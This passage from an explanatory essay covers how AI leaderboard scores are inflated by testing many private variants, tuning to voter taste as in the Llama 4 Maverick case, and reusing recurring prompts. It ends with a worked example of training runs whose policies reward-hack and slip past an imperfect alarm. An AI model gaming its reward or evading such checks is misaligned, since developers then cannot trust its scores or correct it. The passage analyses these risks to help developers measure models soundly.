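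The operators are probably right about luck. The margins of error for the identical copies were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. If 27 equally good variants had random errors of that size, the highest-scoring one would be about 20 points too high on average, or less if each variant received more votes. An error of 20 points is enough to move a model several places, but it is far less than 100 points.

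Most of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between variants. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, says that these differences are not a problem because part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the variant that wins the most votes is also the best one for other purposes, but it may not be if the developer tuned it to please Arena's voters.

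Llama 4 is an example. Meta entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and advertised its score of 1,417 in the launch announcement, but released a different model to the public. The leaderboard's operators described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025) reproduces both statements. The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When the released version joined the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd, according to a post on X that appears in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

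The benchmark's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their policy. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions and that Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental".

Collecting more votes corrects a score inflated by luck, but not one inflated because developers tuned the model to win votes. Under LMArena's May 2025 policy, if more than ten variants were tested privately in parallel, the score stays "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes. Suppose a model's first 3,000 votes overstate its score by 11 points. Adding 2,000 unbiased votes reduces the error to about 7 points, while counting only the fresh votes removes that error. But if voters prefer long answers with emoticons, a model tuned to produce them will keep its advantage in the fresh votes.

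Some questions on Arena also recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts they received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. When they fine-tuned a small model on a mixture with 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons with a Llama model on a set of Arena questions, up from 23.5% with no Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena's operators object that an LLM judge decided these comparisons, so they don't show how much the training would have raised the model's score with human voters. The results still suggest that developers can learn to do well on Arena's kind of question without improving elsewhere.

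Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena publish the scores of all private variants and limit how many each provider can test at once. With all the scores, readers could at least correct for the selection. Arena's operators see less need for limits. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they call it a "positive thing" if testing helps developers adapt models to millions of people's preferences. Testing has also become a large business, with Arena's paid evaluation service reaching $100 million in annualised revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*).

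### When frequent checks add to the risk

Frequent checks during training can mean reusing the same test. Wolf and colleagues evaluated each policy 20 times per round on the same 2,000 instructions. If a developer gave 20 equally good versions of a model the 1,000-question test from the earlier example and kept the winner, its score would be up to 3 points too high. The excess would be smaller in practice, because neighbouring versions of a policy make many of the same mistakes. The winner may still be a sensible choice, but the developer needs a separate test to measure how good it is.

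Developers can avoid most of this by using frequent checks only as an alarm and continuing training unless the score falls by more than a set margin. As with the Ladder, a check that nearly always gives the same result reveals little about the test questions.

Developers can also end up optimising against an alarm if they respond to it only by restarting training. Suppose 90 out of 100 runs end in hacking, and the alarm catches 80% of those and never goes off for an honest run. Then 18 hacking runs and 10 honest ones pass, so a developer who restarts until a run passes has a 64% chance of ending up with a policy that hacks. More restarts don't lower that chance unless the developer closes the loophole first.

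Frequent evaluation lowers the risk when it adds information that the policy and its developers haven't optimised against, such as ratings of new kinds of answer or an audit by a different evaluator. It raises the risk when they keep optimising against the same questions or the same raters' blind spots, because each new result makes it easier to raise the score without improving the policy's output.
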